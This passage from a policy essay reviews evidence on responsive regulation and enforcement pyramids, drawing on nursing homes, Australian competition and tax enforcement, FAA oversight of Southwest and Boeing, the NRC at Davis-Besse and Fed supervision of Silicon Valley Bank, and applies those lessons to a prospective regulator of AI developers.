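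These homes ought to suit a simple theory of deterrence. They had about forty staff each and usually no middle managers, so a director who feared punishment could simply tell people to obey the rules. The researchers asked each director how likely the government was to discover six continuing breaches, how likely it was then to impose each of five sanctions, and how severe each sanction would be. For each sanction, they calculated

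expected loss = chance of detection × chance of the sanction × severity.

The directors' estimates were almost unrelated to how well their homes complied. In the table, a correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the director estimated | Average estimate | Correlation with official compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of federal detection | 76% | 0.01 |
| Chance of state detection | 74% | 0.10 |
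| Chance of losing federal funding for new residents | just under 60% | −0.01 |
| Chance of losing all federal funding | 42% | −0.06 |
| Chance of a state prosecution and conviction | just under 60% | −0.05 |

Only the figure for state detection is statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in compliance. The expected losses from all five sanctions, added together, had a correlation of −0.01 with compliance. Braithwaite and Makkai then looked for directors who might respond more to threats, such as those who owned their homes, were unemotional, or had little belief in the standards. They found no clear effect in any of these groups. Many directors said they had never really thought about sanctions.

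This doesn't show that the homes would have behaved as well with no sanctions. Braithwaite and Makkai thought the directors' estimates were unrealistically high, so the survey mostly compared directors who were worried with directors who were slightly more worried. In *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (1994), they tested the theory again with data from later inspections and found partial support for the idea that homes comply better if the director thinks detection is likely.

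An AI developer employs lawyers to think about sanctions, so it would probably be more attentive to sanctions than a head nurse is. But if the perceived chance of detection matters more than the perceived severity of punishment, an agency may gain more from hiring people who can check a safety report than from asking for a larger maximum fine.

### Trust, a hearing and forgiveness

Friendly treatment was more clearly linked to compliance. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), Braithwaite and Makkai found that nursing homes improved after inspections when managers felt the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. However, inspectors were also more suspicious of homes that seemed at risk of slipping into poor care, so some of the homes they trusted may have been about to improve anyway.

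Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, examined which kinds of fair treatment were linked to better compliance. Inspectors had returned to 341 of the homes, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first visit, so the researchers could measure how much each home had changed. They asked directors whether inspectors were accurate, consistent and unbiased, whether inspectors respected directors' rights, whether mistakes could be corrected, and whether directors had any influence over the process. Only influence predicted improvement. But directors answered most of these questions after the second inspection, so a good result may have made them remember the inspectors more kindly.

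The nursing home inspectors met each home's staff to discuss the initial ratings, and sometimes went back for more evidence before finishing their report. An AI agency could easily do the same, giving a developer accused of leaving something out of a risk report a chance to explain before the agency reached a conclusion.

In another part of the project, Makkai and Braithwaite measured inspectors' attitudes and used them to predict how homes' compliance would change by the next inspection. Inspectors who expressed disapproval and then welcomed the home back into good standing got the best results, followed by permissive inspectors and then by inspectors who condemned homes without forgiving them. Braithwaite calls the combination of disapproval and forgiveness reintegrative shaming. Harris (2007), in *Shaming, Shame and Recidivism*, reported some results consistent with the theory from a survey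 of 652 Australian tax offenders.

An inspector can express disapproval and forgiveness in a private meeting, but has much less control over a newspaper story. *Shaming and Compliance*, a review of the evidence, concludes that naming offenders publicly is a risky tool for regulators because its effects are hard to predict.

### Inspectors' careers and empty compliance

Makkai and Braithwaite also studied whether the industry had captured the inspectors. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) found three separate attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems nursing homes faced in meeting the standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to have less tough attitudes. Those who hoped for a future industry job were more likely to identify with the industry and to sympathise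 with the homes' problems.

These attitudes and career histories did little to explain how toughly inspectors enforced the standards. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends more on the situation than on a person's character or past, and that banning hires from industry would be a mistake. This is encouraging for an AI agency, which would have few sources of technical staff other than the developers. However, tougher inspectors were more likely than softer ones to leave the nursing home agency. Such departures could make an agency more lenient over the years even if no official changed their mind.

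Firms can also satisfy inspectors without doing anything useful. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) calls this ritualism, which means following the required steps while losing sight of their purpose. In one American nursing home, inspectors had ordered the staff to set goals for each resident, and the staff wrote goals that were easy to meet, such as "Smoke in room only 3 days a week." The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but they treated it leniently because a lawyer had given them such a hard time in another case. An AI developer with a legal duty to write a safety framework could likewise fill it with easy commitments, and it could afford lawyers to fight strict enforcement.

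### Whether regulators really escalate

The nursing home studies tested separate parts of responsive regulation. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, tested the theory more directly by surveying large Australian businesses that had dealt with the country's competition regulator. They asked each firm how it and the regulator had reacted to each other during the investigation.

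They distinguished the tit-for-tat version of the theory from a restorative justice version, in which the regulator tries to get the firm to face, take responsibility for and repair the harm it has done.

| Version | Expected effect on firms' behaviour | Expected effect on firms' attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A small amount of evidence | Not found |
| Restorative justice | Not found | Clearer evidence |

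Nielsen and Parker also found little evidence that regulators were using tit-for-tat. Their results are therefore a weak test of whether it works, but they suggest that regulators find it hard to do. Similarly, Welsh (2009), in *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation*, found that Australia's corporate regulator did not use civil penalties as the middle level of an enforcement pyramid, although they fitted there in theory.

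An agency that can check whether an AI developer has filed a complete report can settle for changing the developer's behaviour without changing its attitude. When the agency can't check, it has to rely on the developer's attitude, and this survey gives little reason to think that a better attitude leads to better conduct.

Officials also have to agree on when to escalate. Mascini and Van Wijk reported in 2009 that Dutch food inspectors disagreed about this, and that firms often misread what the inspectors intended. A firm may keep cheating if it mistakes patience for weakness, or stop cooperating if it mistakes advice for an accusation. An AI agency could have one small team handle all nine developers, which should make its decisions more consistent, but it would still have to explain clearly what each step meant.

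### The compliance trap

Christine Parker, who ran the competition survey with Nielsen, had earlier concluded in *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006) that a regulator can escalate skilfully and still fail if the firms it confronts have enough political influence. She drew on 83 interviews about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission: 37 with its staff, 21 with lawyers and other advisers, and 25 with people in businesses or industries affected by its cases. The commission helped pay for the research.

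Parker starts from an older problem called the deterrence trap. When firms are unlikely to get caught, a fine large enough to deter them may also bankrupt them and harm their workers. Australian fines often fell well short of the amount needed to deter. In one of the four price-fixing cases she studied, a group of fire protection companies gained more than 50 times what they paid in penalties.

The commission made up for weak fines with publicity, lengthy investigations and legal action against individual managers. In the 1990s it persuaded the transport company TNT to settle a price-fixing case in one afternoon. It first suggested A$23m in penalties and accepted A$6m. People at TNT told Parker that the press coverage, legal costs and lost management time were reason enough to settle, whatever penalty a court might have imposed.

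TNT then announced that it did not accept any guilt. Other companies also wanted to pay and move on, as they would in a private lawsuit, but the commission wanted a public admission of wrongdoing. The head of one transformer manufacturer, who had cooperated from the first day, told Parker that he had joined a cartel to keep his factory going and save jobs. The commission's chair, Allan Fels, instead described the affair to reporters as secret collusion that had raised everyone's electricity costs.

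Executives complained to ministers and the press. The chairman of the oil company Caltex called Fels's methods "unfair, unjust and immoral". The government did not reappoint Fels's deputy and left the post empty for three years. It gave Fels a term of three years and eight months instead of the usual five, then replaced him with someone business found more acceptable.

Parker describes a dilemma she calls the compliance trap. If a regulator treats a breach as a business expense, firms can pay and carry on as before. If it condemns the breach as wrong, powerful firms may persuade the government to weaken the regulator. She argues that no enforcement technique can solve this, because the regulator needs political support from outside.

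She chose cases that people on both sides considered successful, so the problem may be worse elsewhere. But all four cases involved the same agency, and she had to infer why the government made those appointments. The government later agreed to make price-fixing a crime, and big business went along, so the commission may have changed more minds than the complaints suggest. In *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen argue that both Fels's critics and his admirers oversimplified regulation as either all conflict or all cooperation.

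Parker recommends that regulators refuse settlements in which a firm admits a breach only to end the case. She also wants criminal penalties available, mainly to show firms that the law is serious. She describes one case in which the commission avoided the trap. An insurance company's agents had misled Aboriginal customers in remote parts of northern Australia. Senior executives travelled there to meet the victims, then apologised publicly and paid generous compensation.

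An AI agency could fall into the same trap. The developers are few, wealthy and well connected, and people disagree about how serious many reporting failures are. It would also be hard to arrange a meeting with victims when the harm is the risk of a future catastrophe.

### The Australian tax pyramid

The largest practical use of the enforcement pyramid has been in tax. In July 1997, the Australian Taxation Office began a campaign against the cash economy, or income that people leave out of their accounts. Shover, Job and Carroll report in *Organisational capacity for responsive regulation* that the office adopted responsive regulation several months later and tried it out on small building firms.

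Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* describes the tax office's Compliance Model as three pyramids in one. The first contains the office's responses, from education up to prosecution. The second contains styles of regulation, from letting taxpayers regulate themselves up to strict command. The third contains taxpayers' attitudes, with willing taxpayers at the base and people who have disengaged from the system at the peak. Tax officers are supposed to find out why someone hasn't paid and choose a response that fits.

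In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), Valerie Braithwaite, who helped develop the model, writes that it appealed because the government was about to introduce a goods and services tax and needed the public's cooperation. Tax authorities in the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Indonesia, Timor-Leste and Pennsylvania later adapted the model. These adaptations show that tax officials found it attractive, but they aren't evidence that people paid more tax.

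Officers had trouble putting it into practice. In one exercise, they visited used-car dealers to check their business registrations and build good relationships, but weren't sure whether to also look for signs of tax evasion. The dealers doubted the official reason, because the government already had their registration details, and the tax office did sometimes act on suspicions that arose during a visit. An AI developer would have similar doubts about an informal visit from its regulator, so the agency should say in advance how it might use what it learns.

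The tax office also has to process huge numbers of returns, and Valerie Braithwaite accepts that fixed, automatic procedures work well for most of them. In that respect, responsive regulation is better suited to nine developers than to millions of taxpayers.

Officials in the Chinese province of Jiangsu started with strict enforcement of new energy efficiency rules instead of persuasion, and relaxed once they knew the firms better, according to research by Jungmin Zhu and Marian Chertow described in Regulatory Frontlines. The strict start showed firms that the rules were in force and how to comply with them. The same approach could make sense for a new AI law, although Ayres and Braithwaite would worry about antagonising developers who were already willing to comply.

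### Reduction and legitimacy

Academics and officials have paid far more attention to the pyramid than to the rest of responsive regulation. Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, suggests that officials like it because it gives them a theoretical reason to use their own judgement, and that scholars like it because it offers a practical way to improve regulation without reopening political arguments about the economy. He argues that this focus has led people to neglect the moral and political questions central to Ayres and Braithwaite's book.

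With AI, there seems to be a serious danger that a government will give an agency a list of graded penalties and wide discretion but leave out tripartism, the part of responsive regulation meant to provide oversight of officials.

A different criticism is that escalation works only if firms accept the law. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that whether escalation works depends on regulators' ability to bring the law and firms' sense of right and wrong closer together. Firms have to support what the law requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with its rules on when someone is to blame. The article does not test this hypothesis, but the hypothesis fits Parker's interviews. Most of the companies she studied knew that price-fixing was illegal, but many did not think they deserved to be treated like criminals.

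John Braithwaite himself has added the condition that the law must be just. Otherwise, he says, most of the talk at the base of the pyramid will have to be about whether the law is just. AI developers might agree that nobody should release a catastrophically dangerous model and still think it unfair to punish an incomplete report about a model that has harmed no one. Unless an agency persuades them that the report matters in its own right, it should expect them to see each penalty as an attack.

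### The limits of self-reported compliance

Much of this research relies on managers' accounts of their own firms. In the 1991 nursing home study, interviewers gave directors the official ratings of their homes and asked whether they disagreed. The directors' own ratings had a correlation of 0.88 with the official scores, but this is weaker evidence of honesty than it would be if they had rated their homes independently. The directors lowered only 55 of a possible 12,710 ratings because of something the inspectors had missed. The inspectors may have missed very little, or the directors may have preferred not to mention other problems.

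Braithwaite and Makkai could at least rely on the official scores, because nurses working for the researchers had joined the inspectors at 50 homes and rated them independently, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely. Most surveys lack such a check. When the same manager reports both how the regulator behaved and how well the firm complied, one who feels well treated may answer both questions generously, which makes kind treatment look more effective than it was. Firms and regulators may also disagree about what compliance is, a problem Parker and Nielsen (2009) discuss in *The Challenge of Empirical Research on Business Compliance in Regulatory Capitalism*.

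In a survey of only nine AI developers, researchers could also hardly disguise who had said what, so company lawyers would probably want to review the answers. Even a frank answer could be wrong. A director of nursing can see whether a resident has bedsores, but a developer may sincerely report that its model lacks a dangerous ability because its tests missed it.

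## Case histories from aviation, nuclear power and banking

Official investigators can often find things that surveys and enforcement records miss, because they can demand internal documents and question the officials involved. In the United States they have looked closely at aviation, nuclear power and banking, where regulators deal with the same few firms for years. In most of the cases below, the regulator already had much of the information it needed and did too little with it.

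### How airlines trade reports for leniency

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines and aircraft makers, runs a Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline that reports its own violation gets a letter instead of a fine. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Further Actions Are Needed to Improve FAA's Oversight* (2014), an audit by the transportation department's internal watchdog, lists the main conditions:

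1. The airline tells the FAA as soon as it finds the violation, and before the FAA learns of it some other way.
2. The violation was inadvertent and doesn't cast doubt on the airline's competence.
3. The airline stops the violation immediately.
4. The airline fixes the underlying problem and later audits itself to check that the fix worked.

The second condition stops an airline from skipping an expensive inspection on purpose, reporting itself and keeping the savings.

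In a related programme, pilots, mechanics and other employees report mistakes and hazards, and a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the union decides what to do about them. In another, airlines share data recorded during ordinary flights, with identifying details removed. By 2008, airlines were making more than 100 disclosures of violations a month, according to *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), the report of a panel appointed by the transportation secretary.

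Most of the disclosures in the 2014 audit's sample concerned maintenance, and the leading causes were errors in documents, late inspections and botched repairs. In 2011, one airline reported that it had fitted an aircraft with a battery past its shelf life and flown the aircraft four times. The airline traced the mistake to its parts-tracking system, which was keeping old parts in stock. It corrected the system and had reported no similar incidents since. An inspector who happened to find the battery might have had it replaced without learning about the fault in the tracking system.

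Stimpson and his colleagues interviewed hundreds of people and found more agreement about the value of these programmes than about anything else. Regulators and airlines both said that most of the information behind safety improvements would never surface without them. But both groups benefit from the programmes, and their agreement doesn't show how many accidents the programmes prevented.

The panel also compared the FAA's programme with those of nine other federal agencies. Six never guaranteed leniency, so a firm had to judge its chances from how the agency had treated earlier firms that came forward. An agency that regulated nine AI developers would have few earlier cases, so it would probably have to put any promise of leniency in writing.

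The number of disclosures an airline makes is a poor guide to its safety, because it depends on both how many problems the airline has and what share of them it reports. An airline with 50 problems that reports all of them makes as many disclosures as one with 500 that reports a tenth. Stimpson and colleagues therefore advised the FAA never to judge an airline by the count alone. The same applies to counts of the incident reports that AI developers must send to California.

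### Southwest Airlines

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large piece of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA then required regular checks for cracks in older 737s. On March 14, 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered it had missed some of these checks. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008), 46 of its aircraft had flown without them for up to nine months, carrying about 6 million passengers.

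Southwest told the FAA supervisor overseeing its maintenance the next day. The supervisor had a duty to ground the aircraft, but let them keep flying and encouraged the airline to use the disclosure programme. On March 19 Southwest filed a formal disclosure saying it had stopped the violation. The supervisor knew this was false and accepted the disclosure anyway. The aircraft made 1,451 flights between the first report and the final inspections, which found cracks in five of the planes.

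The airline had therefore reported the missed inspections honestly but misrepresented what it did next. The supervisor kept his response at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid when the rules called for one near the top. He later admitted to investigators that he had been wrong, and said he thought "grounding the SWA aircraft would have negative consequences for the FAA".

Several things had made this easier. The Southwest manager who handled disclosures was a former FAA inspector who had worked under the same supervisor and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the agency. An FAA customer service initiative had defined airlines and other companies as the agency's customers. No one above the supervisor had to approve a disclosure. *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008), the inspector general's testimony to Congress, lists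 eight Southwest violations of four safety directives since December 2006, five of which the FAA had accepted into the programme. In response to the missed crack inspections, the airline proposed to counsel its staff and add one employee.

Two FAA inspectors, Bobby Boutris and Douglas Peters, exposed the arrangement. Inspectors in their office had complained since 2003 that the supervisor was blocking enforcement. On March 22, 2007, one of the two saw a mechanic in Chicago repairing a crack in an aircraft that should already have been grounded. An internal review concluded in April that the supervisor had condoned the flights, but the FAA took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. Meanwhile, someone made an anonymous complaint against one of the whistleblowers. The supervisor reportedly said it came from a Southwest representative. The FAA took the whistleblower off oversight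 work for five months and moved the supervisor to another office.

The inspectors took their case to Congress, which held a hearing on April 3, 2008. By then the FAA had proposed to fine Southwest more than $10 million, and the airline later settled for $7.5 million. Within days of the hearing, the FAA found that American Airlines had not fully complied with a different directive. Facing enforcement, American grounded more than 350 aircraft and cancelled 3,100 flights, and critics who had just accused the FAA of being too close to the airlines complained that it was too harsh.

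The scandal also affected honest reporting. Some airlines told Stimpson and his colleagues that employee reports had dropped substantially after the hearings, although reporting rates across the industry were close to their old level by September. A regulator that lets one firm abuse a disclosure programme may make people at other firms less willing to use it.

### What the FAA changed

The FAA began requiring an office manager's signature on every disclosure, and it agreed to bar former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they had overseen. It resisted the inspector general's call for an independent office to investigate employees' safety concerns, but by 2014 it had an office doing this work under a 2012 law, according to the FAA's *2014 Annual Report* (2021).

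The FAA also refused to rotate supervisors. It estimated that moving all flight inspectors every three years would cost $129.3 million a year, though moving only the principal inspectors would cost $12 million. Stimpson and his colleagues also opposed compulsory rotation, because inspectors develop detailed knowledge of an airline. They suggested that managers from other regions review any office whose leadership had not changed for a set number of years. The transportation secretary adopted this idea with a limit of three years, according to AviationPros' *U.S. Secretary of Transportation Mary E. Peters Announces New Steps*.

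According to the 2014 audit, a new FAA inspector at a major airline accepted three disclosures about flights with too few flight attendants before realising that the agency had already accepted nine similar ones. Most of the offices that the auditors visited relied on inspectors' memories to spot repeat violations, so violations could go unnoticed when inspectors changed. An AI agency that rotated its staff without keeping better records could end up helping a repeat offender.

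The signatures didn't solve the problem of checking either. The DOT Office of Inspector General interviewed 53 inspectors in 2014 and found that none had helped identify the causes of violations, even though they were supposed to under FAA guidance. The files for 77 of 110 disclosures contained no details of a follow-up inspection. Three airlines had skipped the audits of their own fixes.

In 2020 the inspector general again criticised the FAA's oversight of Southwest. AviationPros' *'Diversion, Distraction and Power'* reports the finding that Southwest had carried 17.2 million passengers on more than 150,000 flights in aircraft that did not meet safety standards. A later internal FAA investigation found that mismanagement in the office had continued despite changes of managers and staff. This fits Makkai and Braithwaite's conclusion, drawn from nursing homes, that regulatory capture depends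 more on the situation than on the individual.

### Boeing and delegated certification

The FAA authorises certain Boeing employees to check and approve parts of a design on its behalf, because the company has far more engineers than the agency. This resembles the inspection unit that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted inside each firm under enforced self-regulation.

The arrangement failed with the 737 MAX. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down on the basis of a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off in two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In its final report in 2020, the US House transportation committee found that Boeing had withheld important information about the software. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged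 the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency.

Boeing paid the salaries of its authorised employees, and they had less reason to speak up than the compliance director in Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, who would risk prosecution by keeping quiet.

After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

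In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution, most of it as compensation to airlines, and admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the MAX's software. A law passed the month before gave the FAA more say over which manufacturers' employees could act on its behalf and banned their managers from interfering. The FAA had also taken back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX.

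On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight over Oregon. Investigators found that four bolts were missing. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, and later in January it capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for inadequate training and oversight of its factory workers, and criticised the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in the factory.

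The production cap is a good example of a middle rung in an enforcement pyramid. It cost Boeing money every month without closing the company, and the FAA could relax it in stages. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing issue some safety certificates again, in alternating weeks with FAA inspectors, and in October it raised the cap to 42 aircraft a month. Boeing planned a further increase, to 47, in 2026. The FAA also proposed a $3.1 million fine in September 2025, much less than the price of one aircraft. A cap on how widely a developer could deploy a model might work similarly, since it would hurt the developer more than an ordinary fine and be easier to use than a ban.

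The top of the pyramid was much harder to use. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The department then negotiated a settlement without a conviction, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025. Boeing is one of only two dominant makers of large airliners and also a major defence contractor, so no government is likely to put it out of business. Some AI developers may gain similar protection.

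### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Action Matrix

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates American nuclear plants and keeps its own inspectors at every operating one. Since 2000 it has used a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to supervise each plant. Two kinds of information go into it: the results of NRC inspections, and indicators that the plants report themselves, such as how often important equipment fails. The NRC gives each result a colour, from green (very little effect on safety) through white and yellow to red. In simplified form, the matrix works like this:

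| Column | Typical reason for a plant to be there | NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results are green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two white results | An extra inspection of the cause |
| 3 | One yellow result, or several white ones in the same area | A broader extra inspection |
| 4 | A red result, several yellow ones, or serious problems that persist | A wide-ranging inspection and possible formal orders |
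| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

The matrix resembles an enforcement pyramid, but a plant moves up because its results are bad, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator escalates when a firm refuses to cooperate. Publishing the rules in advance makes it harder for officials to favour one plant and easier for a plant to see how to return to lighter supervision. It also addresses the lawyers' complaint about unequal treatment. But regulators can use the matrix to respond only to problems that someone has found and rated correctly.

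The NRC also has severe powers that it rarely uses. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that in 28 years the commission had issued only one enforcement order shutting down an operating power plant. It issued that order in 1987, after operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania fell asleep on duty.

### Davis-Besse

In early 2001, inspections at a South Carolina plant found serious cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor lid. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat through steel if it leaks. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002.

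The NRC drafted an order to close the plant but did not issue it. It kept negotiating, and in November the two sides agreed on a shutdown in the middle of February. After the plant shut down, workers found cracked tubes, as the NRC had predicted. In March they also found that leaking acid had made a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's lid, which was about six inches thick. Only a bulging steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained at the bottom of the hole. If the lining had given way, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had also failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

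The NRC already had several warnings about this leak. According to GAO, the plant's leakage rate remained well above its historical level after a repair in 1999. Between late 1998 and May 2001, staff cleaned acid deposits out of the air coolers 28 times. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. A FirstEnergy official said he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember them and said he would not have recognised their importance anyway.

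Davis-Besse had only green ratings under the new system until workers found the hole. The NRC considered the plant's owner a good performer, so it gave the plant less attention while the NRC's regional office was short of staff. Going easier on firms with good records is central to both tit-for-tat and Harrington's scheme. Davis-Besse's record was good partly because inspectors had missed problems, and that record was then a reason to inspect the plant less.

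FirstEnergy had also lied to the NRC in five letters in 2001, which said that earlier inspections showed the plant was safe. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) states that the company admitted the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. Prosecutors alleged that the letters described inspections of areas that nobody could reach. The NRC separately fined the company $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history at the time (NRC, 2006). The closure cost far more than these penalties. The plant stayed shut for two years, and repairs and other preparations brought the bill to about $640 million.

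The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely because it wanted to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The commissioners unanimously rejected this conclusion. In his reply as chairman, *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, Meserve (2003) argued that expert staff had agreed there was no significant safety concern about running the reactor until February, that the cracks turned out as they had predicted, and that nobody at the agency had known about the hole.

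Those points about the cracks are fair, but FirstEnergy's false letters were part of the case for waiting. GAO also found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to close a plant and had not properly recorded its reasons. The NRC's own risk estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought even that estimate was too low. A regulator can make this mistake without being captured if it asks for strong evidence of danger before closing a plant but accepts weak evidence of safety from a firm it trusts.

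The problem came to light without a whistleblower, because the NRC had insisted on an inspection, even a late one, and FirstEnergy reported the hole within days of finding it. The NRC then barred the plant from restarting without its approval. It also ordered more thorough examinations of reactor lids across the industry and trained inspectors to recognise acid damage. It rejected GAO's recommendations to write guidance on shutdowns and to find better ways of spotting early signs of decline, arguing that the second would involve it in managing the plants.

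### Lighter nuclear oversight in 2026

On March 25, 2026, the NRC voted for changes that cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent when combined with changes made in 2025 and changes to the security programme, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It cited the industry's better performance, advances in technology, a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order. In April, the commissioners approved plans to halve the resources spent on security inspections. By 2028, plants will run their own security drills while the NRC observes, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports.

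Inspectors will also record fewer problems of very low safety significance, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' analysis *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC made a similar change in 2000, when it limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance. Reports on Davis-Besse then stopped mentioning the leak, because it was still within the legal limit. But inspectors at Davis-Besse had more minor issues than they could follow up, and recording fewer of them could leave more time for the important ones. The commission has told its staff to assess the combined effects by December 2028.

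The nuclear industry's good record is a reasonable argument for fewer inspections. But part of that record comes from inspections, and an agency that makes fewer of them will find it harder to tell whether the plants are still as safe. An AI agency could face the same difficulty if it relaxed supervision after a few years without a serious incident.

### Dedicated teams at the largest banks

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, assigns a permanent supervisory team to each of the largest banks. In 2014, each of the eight most important banking groups had a team of 15 to 20 people who worked only on that group. These teams read the banks' internal reports, some of them daily, meet managers and directors, and choose subjects to examine in depth. Some people want to supervise AI developers the same way.

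A supervisory team that finds a problem normally starts with a confidential "matter requiring attention", which tells the bank to fix it. If the problem is more serious, the team issues a "matter requiring immediate attention". The next steps are lower ratings, which can restrict a bank's expansion, then formal agreements, public orders and fines. Much of this takes place in secret, partly because news that a bank is in trouble could start a run on it. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether supervisors are patiently persuading a bank or favouring it.

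In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Dudley let Beim speak freely to staff, and Beim and a small team interviewed about two dozen people, most of them at the New York Fed. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim reported bluntly that supervisors deferred to the banks and often worried about being wrong or contradicting their superiors.

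This looks like the cultural capture that Kwak describes. Beim found supervisors who relied on the banks for information and did not want to spoil the relationship by pressing too hard for it. He recommended hiring people who were willing to disagree and encouraging them to speak up. The evidence comes from a small number of interviews after a disaster, when people had an obvious reason to say they had seen it coming. Still, the supervisors were describing their own workplace, and their accounts made it look bad.

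Speaking up remained difficult for examiners. In late 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months, citing poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. In 2014 journalists published some of the roughly 46 hours of conversations she had secretly recorded. The Federal Reserve has since given officials in Washington more control over the supervision of the largest banks, so a local team no longer makes the final decisions.

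### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and was not one of the eight largest banking groups. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

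Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published an unusually critical review of its own role. Michael Barr, then its head of supervision, led the review. He blamed the bank's managers first, but he also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not acted firmly enough on the problems they did find.

The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. It had repeatedly broken its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017, and in 2022 it changed its model's assumptions, which made the risk look smaller. Supervisors did not issue a formal finding about how the bank managed this risk until November 2022, four months before it failed. They had rated the bank's management as satisfactory until summer 2022, when they lowered the rating and began preparing an agreement that would require the bank to improve its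 risk management. They had not finished the agreement when the bank collapsed.

Part of the delay came from the bank's growth, which moved it to a supervisory group with stricter standards. The new team took time to get to know the bank. Staff also told the reviewers that in the years before the failure, they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. Barr linked this pressure to a change in policy after 2018, although others have argued that the supervisors had enough authority to act under the existing rules.

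Federal Reserve supervisors were moving up the pyramid, but too slowly, and Silicon Valley Bank's position got worse in the meantime. Nobody at the Federal Reserve seems to have been hiding the bank's problems as a favour. Scholz's model shows the harm from slow detection, but in this case much of the delay came after supervisors had found problems. An AI developer could train a much more capable model in the time these supervisors spent on one agreement. An agency could reduce this risk by setting deadlines after which its response to a serious problem automatically moves up a level, unless a senior official signs a decision to wait.

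Barr wanted supervisors to act faster and more forcefully, but in 2025 his successor, Michelle Bowman, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. The Federal Reserve also made it easier for large banks to count as well managed and announced plans to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Two other bank regulators proposed to reserve formal criticism mainly for practices that could cause material financial harm.

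Bowman argues that supervisors missed the main danger at Silicon Valley Bank because they were busy with less important matters, and the 31 open findings give that view some support. But supervisors often have to criticise weak risk management before it causes losses. If they must show material harm first, they may have to wait until a bank is already in trouble. With AI, waiting for proof of harm could be worse, because some of the most serious risks have no history of smaller losses to measure.

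### Useful disclosure and collusion

The airline with the expired battery and Southwest both reported a violation and at first avoided a fine. The first airline had found the cause of its mistake and corrected it, while Southwest kept flying and its disclosure mainly protected it from punishment. An outsider could not have told the two cases apart from the reports alone, so an agency has to check what a firm does after it reports.

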